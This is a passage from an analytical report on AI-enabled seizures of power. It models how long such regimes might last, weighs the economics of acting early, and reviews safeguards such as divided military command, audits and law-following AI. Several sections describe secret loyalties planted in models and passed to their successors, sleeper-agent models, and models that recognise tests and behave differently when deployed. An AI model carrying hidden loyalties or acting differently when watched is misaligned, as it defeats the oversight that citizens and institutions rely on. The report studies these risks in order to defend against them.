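and the regime could expect to last about 136 years. Foreign intervention and assassination would then make up about 60 per cent of the remaining risk, up from 13 per cent at the start. Most of that would probably come from abroad, since loyal machines would make the ruler hard to assassinate. Tighter control at home would gain him little more. Even if he eliminated coups and uprisings altogether, his regime's expected duration would rise only to 225 years.

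| What AI changes | Annual risk | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% | 15 years | 3% | Practically none |
| Eliminates insider risk | 2.2% | 45 years | 33% | Practically none |
| Cuts insider and mass risks by 95%, others by half | 0.73% | 136 years | 69% | 0.06% |
| Eliminates insider and mass risks, halves others | 0.44% | 225 years | 80% | 1% |
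| Cuts every risk by 99% | 0.067% | 1,500 years | 97% | 51% |

To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need an annual risk of losing power of about 0.07 per cent, 96 times lower than the starting figure. Even if a perfect police force and army removed every other threat, the ruler would still have to make foreign intervention and assassination about 13 times less likely.

A seizure can be irreversible for a decade or for its founder's lifetime under much weaker conditions. The regime with an expected duration of 136 years has a 93 per cent chance of surviving its first ten years and a 69 per cent chance of surviving fifty, even though every exit route remains at least slightly open.

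These estimates may be too long, because closing one exit route can make another more likely. People who can no longer vote a ruler out may take up arms, and neighbours may attack a country whose automated army frightens them. If closing the insider route doubled all the other risks, the expected duration would be 22.5 years instead of 45.

AI could also raise every risk by speeding up events. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that new technology and social change cause most wars and shifts of power, and that both would come faster if AI did the thinking. If upheavals came ten times as often, 136 years would shrink to about 14.

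On the other hand, uncertainty about the risk makes very long survival more likely than the average risk implies. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a regime's annual risk of falling is 0.73 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that the regime is almost perfectly secure, with an annual risk of 0.01 per cent. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 9 per cent, almost all of which comes from the second case. Using the average risk, 0.66 per cent, would give about 0.1 per cent. A forecast of permanence therefore depends on how likely a regime is to be that secure, and the record of ordinary dictatorships provides little evidence about that.

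### Lock-in escape velocity

The example so far assumes a constant risk. In MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, a government instead uses each secure period to gain another that is twice as long. Ten such periods, starting with one of ten years, would last 10 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10,230 years in total.

Suppose the government has a 20 per cent chance of falling in each stage. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. That is far better than it could expect with a 20 per cent risk in every decade, which would leave it practically no chance of lasting even 1,000 years. The government would still fall eventually, even though the annual risk roughly halves from one stage to the next, because each further stage reduces its chance of having survived by a fifth.

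To have a real chance of permanence, the government has to reduce the risk faster. If the chance of failure itself halves at each stage, from 20 per cent to 10, 5 and so on, the chance of never failing is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65 per cent.

The failure chances in this case never add up to more than 40 per cent, however many stages follow. A regime can last for ever only if the sum of its failure chances has a limit. If the chances fall more slowly, to 10 per cent in the second stage, 6.7 in the third and 5 in the fourth, the sum grows without limit and the regime is certain to fall eventually.

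| Chance of failure in successive stages | Chance of lasting 70 years | Chance of lasting 10,230 years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, … | 51% | 11% | None |
| 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5%, … | 67% | 54% | None |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 68% | 65% | 65% |

Nobody who watched a single regime survive its first 70 years could tell which of these paths it was on.

The risk might keep falling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a dominant institution could spread the cost of stability over many decades, learn from experience how to build more stable AI, and put off deciding exactly what to preserve. Some of the spending would also have lasting benefits. For example, once a government had set up a system for continuously checking its most important AI, it might be able to make itself much more stable at little extra cost. MacAskill adds that a civilisation might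 eventually discover every important technology, after which no invention could threaten its rulers.

But a government would have to survive until then, and each new stage could bring inventions that its existing defences were not designed to stop. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow that each further gain in stability might be harder to achieve than the last. A ruler who controlled only one country would face foreign states that were improving their own AI during every stage. His annual risk of losing power might fall quickly at first, as he disarmed his opponents at home, and then level off at the risk posed by foreign states.

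The idea also applies beyond dictatorships. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have reached escape velocity for some of their values. The Constitution has preserved these values in recognisable form for more than 200 years, and they could last much longer if the country led the development of superintelligence and built AI to enforce them. In that case, the rules for choosing rulers would persist even though the rulers themselves change every few years.

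### One cause, several routes

Someone who doubts that a seizure could be irreversible might multiply the probabilities of four of the premises: that AI can neutralise elections and courts, replace enforcers, stop opponents from organising, and carry the regime past its founder's death. If each has a 34 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.34⁴, or about 1.3 per cent.

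They are not independent, because all four depend heavily on whether AI becomes very capable and reliably obeys its owner. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of such AI, and that each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true with it and a 10 per cent chance without it. Each premise still has a 34 per cent chance overall. But the chance that all four are true is now

0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 20 per cent,

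about fifteen times as high. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability takes account of the premises already granted. In this example, anyone who learns that AI can neutralise the courts should raise the chance that it can replace enforcers from 34 to about 74 per cent.

Tom Davidson describes how a single advance could have this effect. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he talks about a "phase shift" when AI can fully replace people in the government and the army. A leader still needs officials and soldiers while AI only helps them, but once it can replace them, mutinies, strikes and bureaucratic delay all lose their force at about the same time. The ways a regime can fall were already connected before AI, since most uprisings succeed only if soldiers refuse to shoot. A ruler who replaces his soldiers therefore protects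 himself against both the soldiers and the crowd.

The premise about foreign states is less closely tied to the others. Very capable AI helps a ruler against opponents at home, but it helps him against foreign rivals only if it is better than theirs. If every major power had equally capable and obedient systems, he might be safe from his own people while foreign armies remained as dangerous as before.

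The same dependence could bring a regime down. If one model ran the prime minister's drones, cameras, payroll and censorship, a single failure of loyalty could let soldiers mutiny, crowds gather and judges enforce their rulings in the same week. If the regime expected to last 136 years also faced a 1 per cent annual risk of such a failure, its expected duration would fall to about 58 years. She could use four unrelated systems so that one failure would not disable everything. But if each had the same 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one failure in a year would rise to almost 4 per cent, and she would have to survive it.

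Doubts about loyalty could also prevent a seizure. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may be less willing to use AI to take it if they fear the AI will turn on them. The attempts that do occur may therefore come mostly from leaders with good reason to trust their systems. If so, regimes that took power with AI would last longer than the reliability of a typical AI system would suggest. Overconfident leaders would weaken this effect, since they might go ahead with systems they should not trust.

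### Published estimates

Researchers have published several probabilities, each for a different event. Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (80,000 Hours, 2024) has the most explicit calculation, for a totalitarian regime that dominates at least a substantial part of the world and lasts for many millennia or for ever. Over roughly the next century, Clare gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes such entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) also puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%".

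Clare calls his calculation highly simplified and says all three numbers are very uncertain. The last, a 5 per cent chance of success, matters most, because the result would still be only about 4 per cent if the first two each rose to 90 per cent. He chose that figure partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so he is already assuming that people will try to prevent such a regime. He also describes a totalitarian government entrenching itself in one large country without dominating the others, which is closer to an AI-enabled seizure of a single state, but he gives no separate figure for that case.

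On Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a *world* government lasting a thousand years will emerge within the next thousand years. He also gave conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes, of 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over that period and 25 per cent if only one country remains. That 250-fold difference fits the example above, in which most of the risk to a well-protected regime comes from outside. The technology he considered was genetic screening for personality, not AI. He put the probability at 3 per cent if parents could use it freely and 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively.

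More recent estimates are of the chance of losing democracy, not of how long the loss would last. In his 2025 interview, Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 per cent from existing political trends without AI. He also expects the danger to pass if AI systems throughout the government and the army come to follow the law and protect the balance of power. After that, he thinks, a country could lose its democracy only if most of its people wanted to.

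In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, already are. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median forecast was about two. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance of at least four and a 5 per cent chance of at least five. The question covers democratic decline from any cause, with or without a coup, and would count a country that lost its democracy in 2039 and recovered it in 2041.

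Two further estimates concern lock-in. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good or bad the long-run future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Some of this reduction could come from good outcomes, or from bad ones that involve no dictator. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, leaving aside disruption by aliens. They could be right even if nobody ever tried to build such a society.

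These estimates differ in what has to happen, when it has to start and how long it has to last, so they cannot be ranked from optimistic to pessimistic. Caplan's 5 per cent over a thousand years, spread evenly, is about 0.5 per cent per century, which is close to Clare's 0.3 per cent, but only Caplan's estimate requires a world government. Davidson's 10 per cent is about thirty times Clare's figure, yet both could be correct, because a coup in Washington might succeed and the resulting regime might collapse within a few years.

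Combining Davidson's figure with the earlier example shows how much the required duration matters. If the coup he describes produced the regime with an expected duration of 136 years, the chance that a coup would occur within 30 years and the regime would then last at least 50 years would be 0.10 × 0.69, or about 7 per cent. For a regime lasting at least 1,000 years, the chance would be about 0.006 per cent.

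### Which premises finality needs

More of the premises must hold for a seizure of power to be permanent than for it to last a decade. Some past dictatorships lasted for decades while relying entirely on human soldiers, so a ruler does not need full automation to survive that long.

| Premise | Exit routes it closes | Strength of the evidence | Does finality need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, courts and the press could not remove the ruler | Election defeat, court rulings, resignation after a scandal | Moderate for a sudden seizure backed by force; weak for a gradual one | Yes, and so does a single decade without correction |
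| The ruler could do without human soldiers, officials and workers | Insider coups, mutinies, strikes | Strong that refusal can bring down a ruler; weak that full replacement is near | Yes, almost completely; partial replacement might be enough for decades |
| Surveillance could stop organised resistance | Mass uprisings, coordinated strikes, some plots | Moderate that it reduces protest; weak that it could stop all resistance | Not in full; the ruler only has to prevent or defeat resistance that could remove him |
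| Foreign states and rival holders of AI could not undo the seizure | Invasion, embargo, resistance by domestic rivals | Strong that nuclear weapons deter invasion; weak that one country could dominate the rest | Yes, through global dominance or a permanent advantage in defence; deterrence might be enough for decades |
| The regime would survive its founder | The ruler's death, a struggle over the succession | Strong for the first year after a death in office; weak for centuries | Yes, unless the founder never dies |
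| The AI would stay loyal | Disobedience by machines, gradual change in their aims | Weak; current training often fails to carry over to new situations | Yes, wherever AI has replaced people |
| The annual risk would keep falling fast enough | None by itself; it keeps closed routes from reopening | Theoretical only | Yes, but a regime could outlive its founder without it |

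## Does the risk of irreversibility justify acting before a first seizure?

An AI-enabled regime might last for decades or longer, but that alone does not justify acting now. Safeguards have drawbacks, and lawmakers who wait will know more about which ones work. Economists have studied this kind of choice for fifty years, mostly in environmental policy.

### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry asked when a society should avoid actions it cannot undo, such as building on wild land. They found that if people will later learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone is worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests. Economists call this extra amount option value, or quasi-option value.

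Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, with two periods. His model also fits a decision about AI. Suppose a parliament has to decide whether to give the prime minister sole command of the army's AI systems, and could never take that command back. Sole command would allow faster decisions, worth 10 units this year. By next year, experts will know whether the arrangement is safe. If it is, it will bring another 60 units of benefit, and if it isn't, it will do 40 units of harm. The two cases are equally likely.

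Granting the command now is worth 10 + (60 − 40)/2 = 20 units on average. If parliament waits, it gains nothing this year, but next year it can grant the command only if the arrangement is safe, which is worth (60 + 0)/2 = 30. A parliament that forgot it was about to learn something would value waiting at only 10 units, the average benefit of granting the command next year, and would wrongly grant it now. The difference between 30 and 10 is the option value. In general it equals

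E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),

where *B*₀ is next year's benefit without the irreversible step, *B*₁ is the benefit with it, and E means the average over what parliament might learn. The result is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts cannot be worse on average than choosing before. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Waiting is better only because granting the command is irreversible and parliament expects to learn more. If parliament could take the command back, it should grant it at once and withdraw it if it proved unsafe, a plan worth 40 units. If parliament had nothing to learn, granting the command now would be worth 20 units and waiting only 10. The OECD likewise lists three conditions, which are uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to gather information.

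This is a good reason for governments to be careful about what they automate. It applies less easily to safeguards, because a society chooses whether to build on its own land, whereas a usurper chooses when to seize power and may do so while lawmakers are still studying the problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes a similar difficulty with climate change. If damage builds up during the delay, "wait and learn" uses up the options it was supposed to preserve, and it may be better to "act, then learn". Regulators would then pay for a precaution they might never need, as an investor pays for an option.

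Lawmakers can't rely on more capable AI to solve the problem later, because people could seize power with AI of only intermediate ability and would then control the more capable systems that came afterward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does recommend waiting for more capable AI to help with some other problems. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until superintelligent AI could help them decide how to govern such settlements.

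### When learning favours waiting

Later research showed that expecting to learn more does not always favour early action. In 1980 Larry Epstein published a general test for when the prospect of better information should make people more cautious today.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied the test to a substance that accumulates and may prove toxic. They compared two economies that face the same danger, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. That economy has a reason to delay, since it can later match its effort to the actual danger. It also has a reason to cut back early, since bad news would be worse if a lot of the substance had already built up.

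In their model, the prospect of learning justifies more prevention today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike uncertainty, and prudence measures how much more they save when the future becomes less certain. If *v*(*c*) is the benefit from consuming an amount *c*, risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. For a common family of benefit functions, *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition *P* > 2*A* reduces to γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't establish whether γ is below 1.

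Irreversibility strengthens the case for early prevention when this condition holds. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information lowered the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when society could not remove the substance faster than it decayed. With γ = 2, the two effects worked against each other, and the outcome depended on how much people expected to learn. In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) therefore investigate how economic theory "may, or may not" justify precaution. In *Option Value and Precaution* (2012), they wrote that the advice to act early has "a weak economic basis" because of these other effects.

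These findings are about whether expecting to learn more should *increase* early effort. They don't show that early effort is wasted, since a safeguard may be worth adopting whether or not anyone expects to learn more. A sudden seizure is more like building on wild land than emitting a pollutant, because it either happens or it doesn't. The pollutant model fits better where a government comes to depend on AI office by office, and each step makes the next harder to reverse.

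### How long the regime has to last

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a successful seizure, the resulting regime does 100 units of harm a year, and a safeguard costing 10 units would halve the chance. If the regime lasts five years, it does 500 units of harm. The safeguard removes half a percentage point of risk, so on average it prevents 0.005 × 500 = 2.5 units, which is less than it costs. If the regime lasts 500 years, the safeguard prevents 250 units.

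| Duration of the regime | Average harm avoided | Net benefit after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| 15 years | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 20 years | 10 | 0 |
| 45 years | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 136 years | 68 | 58 |
| 500 years | 250 | 240 |

On these numbers, the safeguard breaks even if the regime would last 20 years, so the regime has to last a long time, but not forever, to justify it. The durations of 15, 45 and 136 years are the earlier illustrative figures for a regime that AI doesn't help, one that AI protects from insiders, and one that AI protects in several ways.

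The safeguard might be justified even if AI doesn't make regimes more durable, because the harm continues if another autocracy replaces the first. At the median length of past unbroken stretches of autocracy, 23 or 28 years, the safeguard would save 11.5 or 14 units. So a person who thought AI made seizures more likely, but no harder to reverse than past ones, could still have reason to adopt the safeguard.

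The break-even duration in years is

*T* = *C* / (*p* × *f* × *H*),

where *C* is the safeguard's cost, *p* the chance of a seizure without it, *f* the fraction of that chance it removes and *H* the harm per year. If the chance of a seizure is 10 per cent, as in Davidson's guess for the United States over 30 years, the safeguard breaks even after two years. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the regime has to last 200 years.

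Economists often count future harm for less than present harm. If each year's harm counts for 2 per cent less than the previous year's, the break-even duration rises to about 26 years, and even a permanent regime would justify spending at most about 25 units. At 5 per cent, the 10-unit safeguard would be worth buying only if the regime lasted for ever. Many philosophers reject this practice for harms such as lost freedom, because people born later have just as strong a claim to freedom.

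Others would object to measuring lost freedom in units. Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversible harm, drawn from environmental ethics, in which the extinction of a species differs in kind from a loss of money. No amount of money can replace the species, though its loss isn't infinitely bad. The loss of self-government may be similar. This explains why people might give up more to prevent it than the arithmetic suggests, but not how much more.

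### Acting now or in five years

Even if a safeguard is worth its cost, it may be better to adopt one later. Suppose half of the 1 per cent risk falls within the next five years. A safeguard adopted now would halve the total risk, avoiding 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that lawmakers who waited five years would learn enough to design a safeguard that costs the same but removes 80 per cent of the remaining risk. Waiting would then avoid 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, so acting now is better. If only a fifth of the risk fell within the five years, waiting would avoid 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 points and would be better.

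A longer-lasting regime raises the value of acting now and the value of waiting to learn more in the same proportion, so the regime's duration doesn't affect which is better. Irreversibility can be a reason to value safeguards, but the case for hurrying depends on whether the danger will arrive before we know more. So the possibility that an advanced military could automate a few critical units within several years is a better reason to hurry than the possibility of a regime that lasts a million years.

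### Why trial and error can fail

People usually learn to manage dangers by making mistakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that this cannot work for disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, because "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Societies have to anticipate such disasters and pay to prevent them before the first one occurs.

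Bostrom's claim is narrower than people sometimes assume. He counts "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as horrible but endurable for humanity, because humanity could eventually recover. An AI-enabled dictatorship in one country would usually be endurable in the same sense. But Bostrom also recognises disasters that are final for one group, such as its permanent enslavement. A seizure could be final in this sense for that country's citizens, even if everyone else learned from it.

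A society may see failed attempts to seize power before a successful one. About half of the coup attempts since 1950 have failed. If AI-enabled attempts had the same odds, the first would have an even chance of failing and giving lawmakers a warning. If safeguards cut the success rate to one in ten, that chance would rise to 90 per cent. An imperfect early safeguard can therefore also give a society more chances to learn from failed attempts.

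A failed coup can lead a country to strengthen its safeguards, but plotters also learn from failure, and they may learn faster than parliaments. Spain responded well to the failed coup of February 1981, in which armed officers held its parliament hostage overnight. Courts imprisoned the leaders, and a 1984 law strengthened the civilian defence minister's control over the military chiefs. Germany did much worse after Adolf Hitler's failed putsch in Munich in 1923. Hitler served about nine months of a five-year sentence and concluded that he should seek power through elections.

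People can also learn from gradual takeovers, as the opposition did in Poland and Hungary, and from experiments. Forethought points out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Lawmakers can therefore study secret loyalty before anyone uses it. Such experiments show that a threat is possible, but not how often anyone will attempt it. A plot that needed only a few people and their AI systems would leave fewer witnesses to warn the public than an ordinary coup.

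### Irreversible harm on both sides

Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can relive an afternoon spent playing tennis. Calling a harm irreversible is therefore not enough to choose between two policies. His earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* also says that irreversible harms are sometimes "on all sides of social problems".

A safeguard can cause such harm. If a government set up an agency to stop AI-enabled coups and let it inspect every data centre and read the messages of anyone it suspects, an elected leader who wanted to stay in power would inherit that agency. Bostrom himself warns in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that officials could use speculative risks to justify oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, and that clumsy precautions could increase the danger.

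Governments have sometimes given such powers back. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions. But they also write that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance powers, which Americans came to accept.

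Doing nothing also closes off options. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development as chips spread to more countries and researchers publish ways to train models across scattered computers. The paper recommends acting early because nobody knows how much spread would be too much. But tight central control over chips and models, which might preserve that ability, could also give an incumbent the means to seize power.

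We should compare the risk a safeguard removes with the risk it adds. If the 10-unit safeguard removed 0.5 percentage points of risk but added 0.3 by creating powers that a ruler could abuse, the net reduction would be 0.2 points and the break-even duration would rise from 20 years to 50. If it added 0.5 points, no duration could justify it, because a longer regime would make both risks worse. A rule that divides power among several people is less likely to add this risk than one that creates a powerful new enforcer.

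In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster. But he points out that taking precautions against every risk would mean forbidding every possible step, including doing nothing.

### Tiny probabilities and vast harms

An argument from average harm can justify almost anything if the possible harm is large enough. Bostrom calculates that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ more human lives, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. By the same reasoning, if an AI-enabled regime would last a million years, the 10-unit safeguard would break even at a one-in-five-million chance of a seizure, which nobody can tell from zero. A critic could reply that the safeguard had an equally tiny chance of causing a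 permanent tyranny, and the two claims would cancel out.

The case for safeguards can avoid this problem by counting only the first 80 years of a regime, roughly one lifetime. The chance of a seizure then has to be at least 0.25 per cent, or one in 400, for the safeguard to break even. People can argue about whether the risk is that high by looking at past coups, the state of automation and who commands the machines.

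Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) objects to using even probabilities like these. An insurer can price a car policy from millions of past accidents, but AI risks have no useful set of similar past events and no precise model, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to treating the example's 1 per cent as a measurement, but a weaker one to the break-even calculation, which shows how high the risk must be for a given safeguard to be worth its cost. A government that decides to do nothing also has to assume that the risk is below that level.

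### Rules aimed at the wrong threat

Early rules may also target a danger that never appears. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to fix categories in place while the technology is still changing. For example, a law that distinguishes only between automated and human decisions could discourage better forms of oversight that fit neither category. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them before the law passed in 2024.

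Lawmakers can reduce this danger by writing rules about power instead of technology. A rule that no one person may command most of a country's armed force would still make sense if another weapon replaced drones. Lawmakers can also make a rule expire unless parliament renews it, which makes a mistake easier to correct. But a would-be ruler with a majority in parliament could then let the rule lapse.

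### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which they describe as "taking actions before harm occurs" so that society can limit the damage when it does. They recommend protecting the free press, strengthening technical expertise in government, building early-warning systems and making AI widely available to defenders. They reject nonproliferation, which limits how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, because it concentrates control and creates single points of failure. Their disagreement with Forethought is smaller than it looks, because they too see a serious risk that AI will concentrate power and enable authoritarianism, and resilience also requires action in advance.

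Their 2026 essay gives three signs that a government response is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: the response restricts people because of harm that hasn't yet happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause that harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A presidential order banning the release of downloadable models would show all three. An ordinary law dividing command of military AI among several officials would show only the first, since it would restrict the people most able to stage a coup.

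Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience has worked well against computer attacks because defenders could find and repair their weaknesses with the same tools that attackers used. But the victims of a computer worm usually keep control of their institutions while they repair the damage, unlike the victims of a successful seizure of power. Resilience against a seizure therefore requires courts, regional governments, companies or armed forces that are already independent of the ruler and can still act afterwards.

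The urgency of safeguards depends partly on how fast governments adopt AI. A ruler cannot use an automated army until the military has adopted the technology, whereas a criminal can misuse a model as soon as he has access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through organisations, while the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced systems would be slow to spread. Slow adoption would give legislators more time, though an arms race could shorten it.

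### What to buy, and who should act

The risk of a long-lasting seizure is a good reason to take some action before the threat matures, but it doesn't justify every safeguard. If the chance of a seizure is 1 per cent, a rule that halves it at a cost of 1 unit breaks even if the seizure would last two years. At a cost of 100 units, the same rule breaks even only if the seizure would last 200 years. The case for early adoption is therefore strongest for cheap rules that are useful anyway and that a later parliament can repeal. Expensive or intrusive rules require better evidence about the risk and their effectiveness.

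The argument also leaves open who should act. A legislature can bind the head of government, but it may be slow or already loyal to him. Although an AI company can change how it trains its models within months, its leaders may be the ones who want power. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, yet advises most people to bear it in mind for now rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

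Davidson and colleagues give another reason to act early, which doesn't depend on how long a regime would last. Powerful people have good reason to support limits while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. A president who expects to leave office in two years may want to restrict what her successor can do with the army's drones, but she will have less reason to want those restrictions if she decides to stay.

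## Which safeguards must exist beforehand, and could a would-be ruler remove them?

Suppose the president restricts what her successor can do with the army's drones. The successor will inherit the restrictions, along with most of the powers he needs to undo them. A useful safeguard therefore has to keep AI from closing off a way to reverse a seizure of power, and also withstand the person with the most reason to cancel it.

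| Safeguard | Exit route it protects | When it must be in place | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one person commands enough automated force for a coup | Refusal by officers, insider removal | Before the army deploys large autonomous units | The legislature, if it is a statute; the head of government, if it is only an order |
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | Resistance by part of the armed forces | Before the first large contracts | The defence ministry, through its purchasing |
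| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Mutiny, enforcement of court rulings | Before AI replaces people who could refuse | Anyone able to retrain or replace the model |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Every route that depends on state forces obeying the law | Before AI does most of the work of building new AI | The developer, unless a law requires them |
| Limits on domestic surveillance | Protests, strikes, opposition campaigns | Now, since cheap models can already read everything people write | The legislature; agencies can also ignore them in secret |
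| Access to advanced AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | Elections, impeachment, court rulings | Before the government relies on AI that they can't check | The developer, or whoever pays for the access |

Forethought recommends versions of all these safeguards except the general limits on surveillance. None of them keeps the foreign route open, which depends on other countries keeping up in AI.

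Forethought suggests dividing command by passing orders to military AI through several officials, or by requiring approval from several senior ones, with a possible veto for judges. This would give a few people the power that Colonel Cho had when he stopped his reinforcements at a bridge in Seoul. How well it works depends partly on who appoints them. If three officials must approve an illegal order and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the order gets through one time in eight. If the president has chosen all three for their loyalty and each has only a 10 per cent chance of refusing, it gets through 73 per cent of the time.

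Audits have to start early because a secret loyalty can spread. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces his staff with obedient AI and has it build a secret loyalty into the next model, which passes the loyalty on to its successors. If auditors first inspect a model when the army buys it, the AI tools they use might already share the loyalty. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code used to train it. It also wants security inside AI companies that can stop even senior executives from tampering. 80,000 Hours considers audits and internal security among the more tractable measures.

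### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Training military AI to refuse unlawful orders could restore some of the protection that disappears when machines replace soldiers.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve the people who direct them only within the law, and should refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law for anyone. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, developers could train them to follow a much wider range of laws than if programmers had to translate statutes into code, as earlier scholars imagined. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on AI agents. In a coup, punishing the person who gave the order is a poor substitute for such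 duties, because a successful usurper controls the prosecutors.

Some developers already have written rules of this kind. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check it, and whether they are acting openly. An absolute rule also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy.

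OpenAI's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, approaches the problem less directly. The December 2025 version bars them from illegal activity and rules out their use for mass surveillance, for persecution or to erode participation in civic processes. It also instructs them not to take it on themselves to enforce the law. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to object openly, without sabotage or deception. Under either set of rules, a model should refuse to help with a coup but not try to defeat the plotters on its own initiative.

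These rules may be weakest in military and intelligence use, where they matter most. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the models it offers to the general public and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. American defence and intelligence agencies use separate versions called Claude Gov.

A ruler whose soldiers refuse orders has to recruit and train new ones, but if his machines refuse, he may only have to install a different model. The protection that machine refusal offers therefore depends on who is allowed to replace the model and who would notice. Forethought proposes recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keeping it in several safe places. A legislature that held one of these records and could inspect the army's systems could detect a secret replacement.

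Trained behaviour often fails in unfamiliar situations, and copies of one model may all fail together. But independent testers could put a military model through thousands of simulated illegal orders before the army used it, which no one could have done with Colonel Cho. A model that recognised the tests might still behave differently in a real crisis.

### Who decides what is lawful?

Suppose the supreme court orders the prime minister to hold the election she postponed, and her attorney general advises that the order is invalid. AI security systems trained to "follow the law" would have to choose between the court's order and the attorney general's advice. Forethought acknowledges that it isn't clear how AI should interpret the law when parties make contradictory claims.

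The simplest rule would be for AI systems to obey the highest court, but that works only while the court is independent. Venezuela's supreme court endorsed Nicolás Maduro's false election result in 2024, so AI systems that deferred to it would have helped him stay in power. If developers instead let the AI judge legitimacy, whoever trained it would gain great influence over the outcome. Some harmful acts may also be legal. Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system might break no existing law, so lawmakers would have to ban it separately.

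A few narrow prohibitions could reduce the problem. For example, armed systems could refuse to enter parliament against the wishes of its members, arrest judges or change their own chain of command, whatever the government's lawyers advised. An AI that was unsure about a domestic order could stop and ask several named institutions for a decision. Waiting is usually safer than acting when the order is to use force against citizens. Waiting would be much more dangerous in a war, where an enemy could forge a court order to halt a country's defences, so these rules should cover only the use of force at home.

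### The removal objection

Even a well-written rule is useless if the would-be ruler can remove it. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might well cancel many of its proposed safeguards before seizing power, and 80,000 Hours raises the same objection. The problem is especially serious for self-coups, because an elected leader already directs the ministries that buy AI and appoints many of the people who oversee it.

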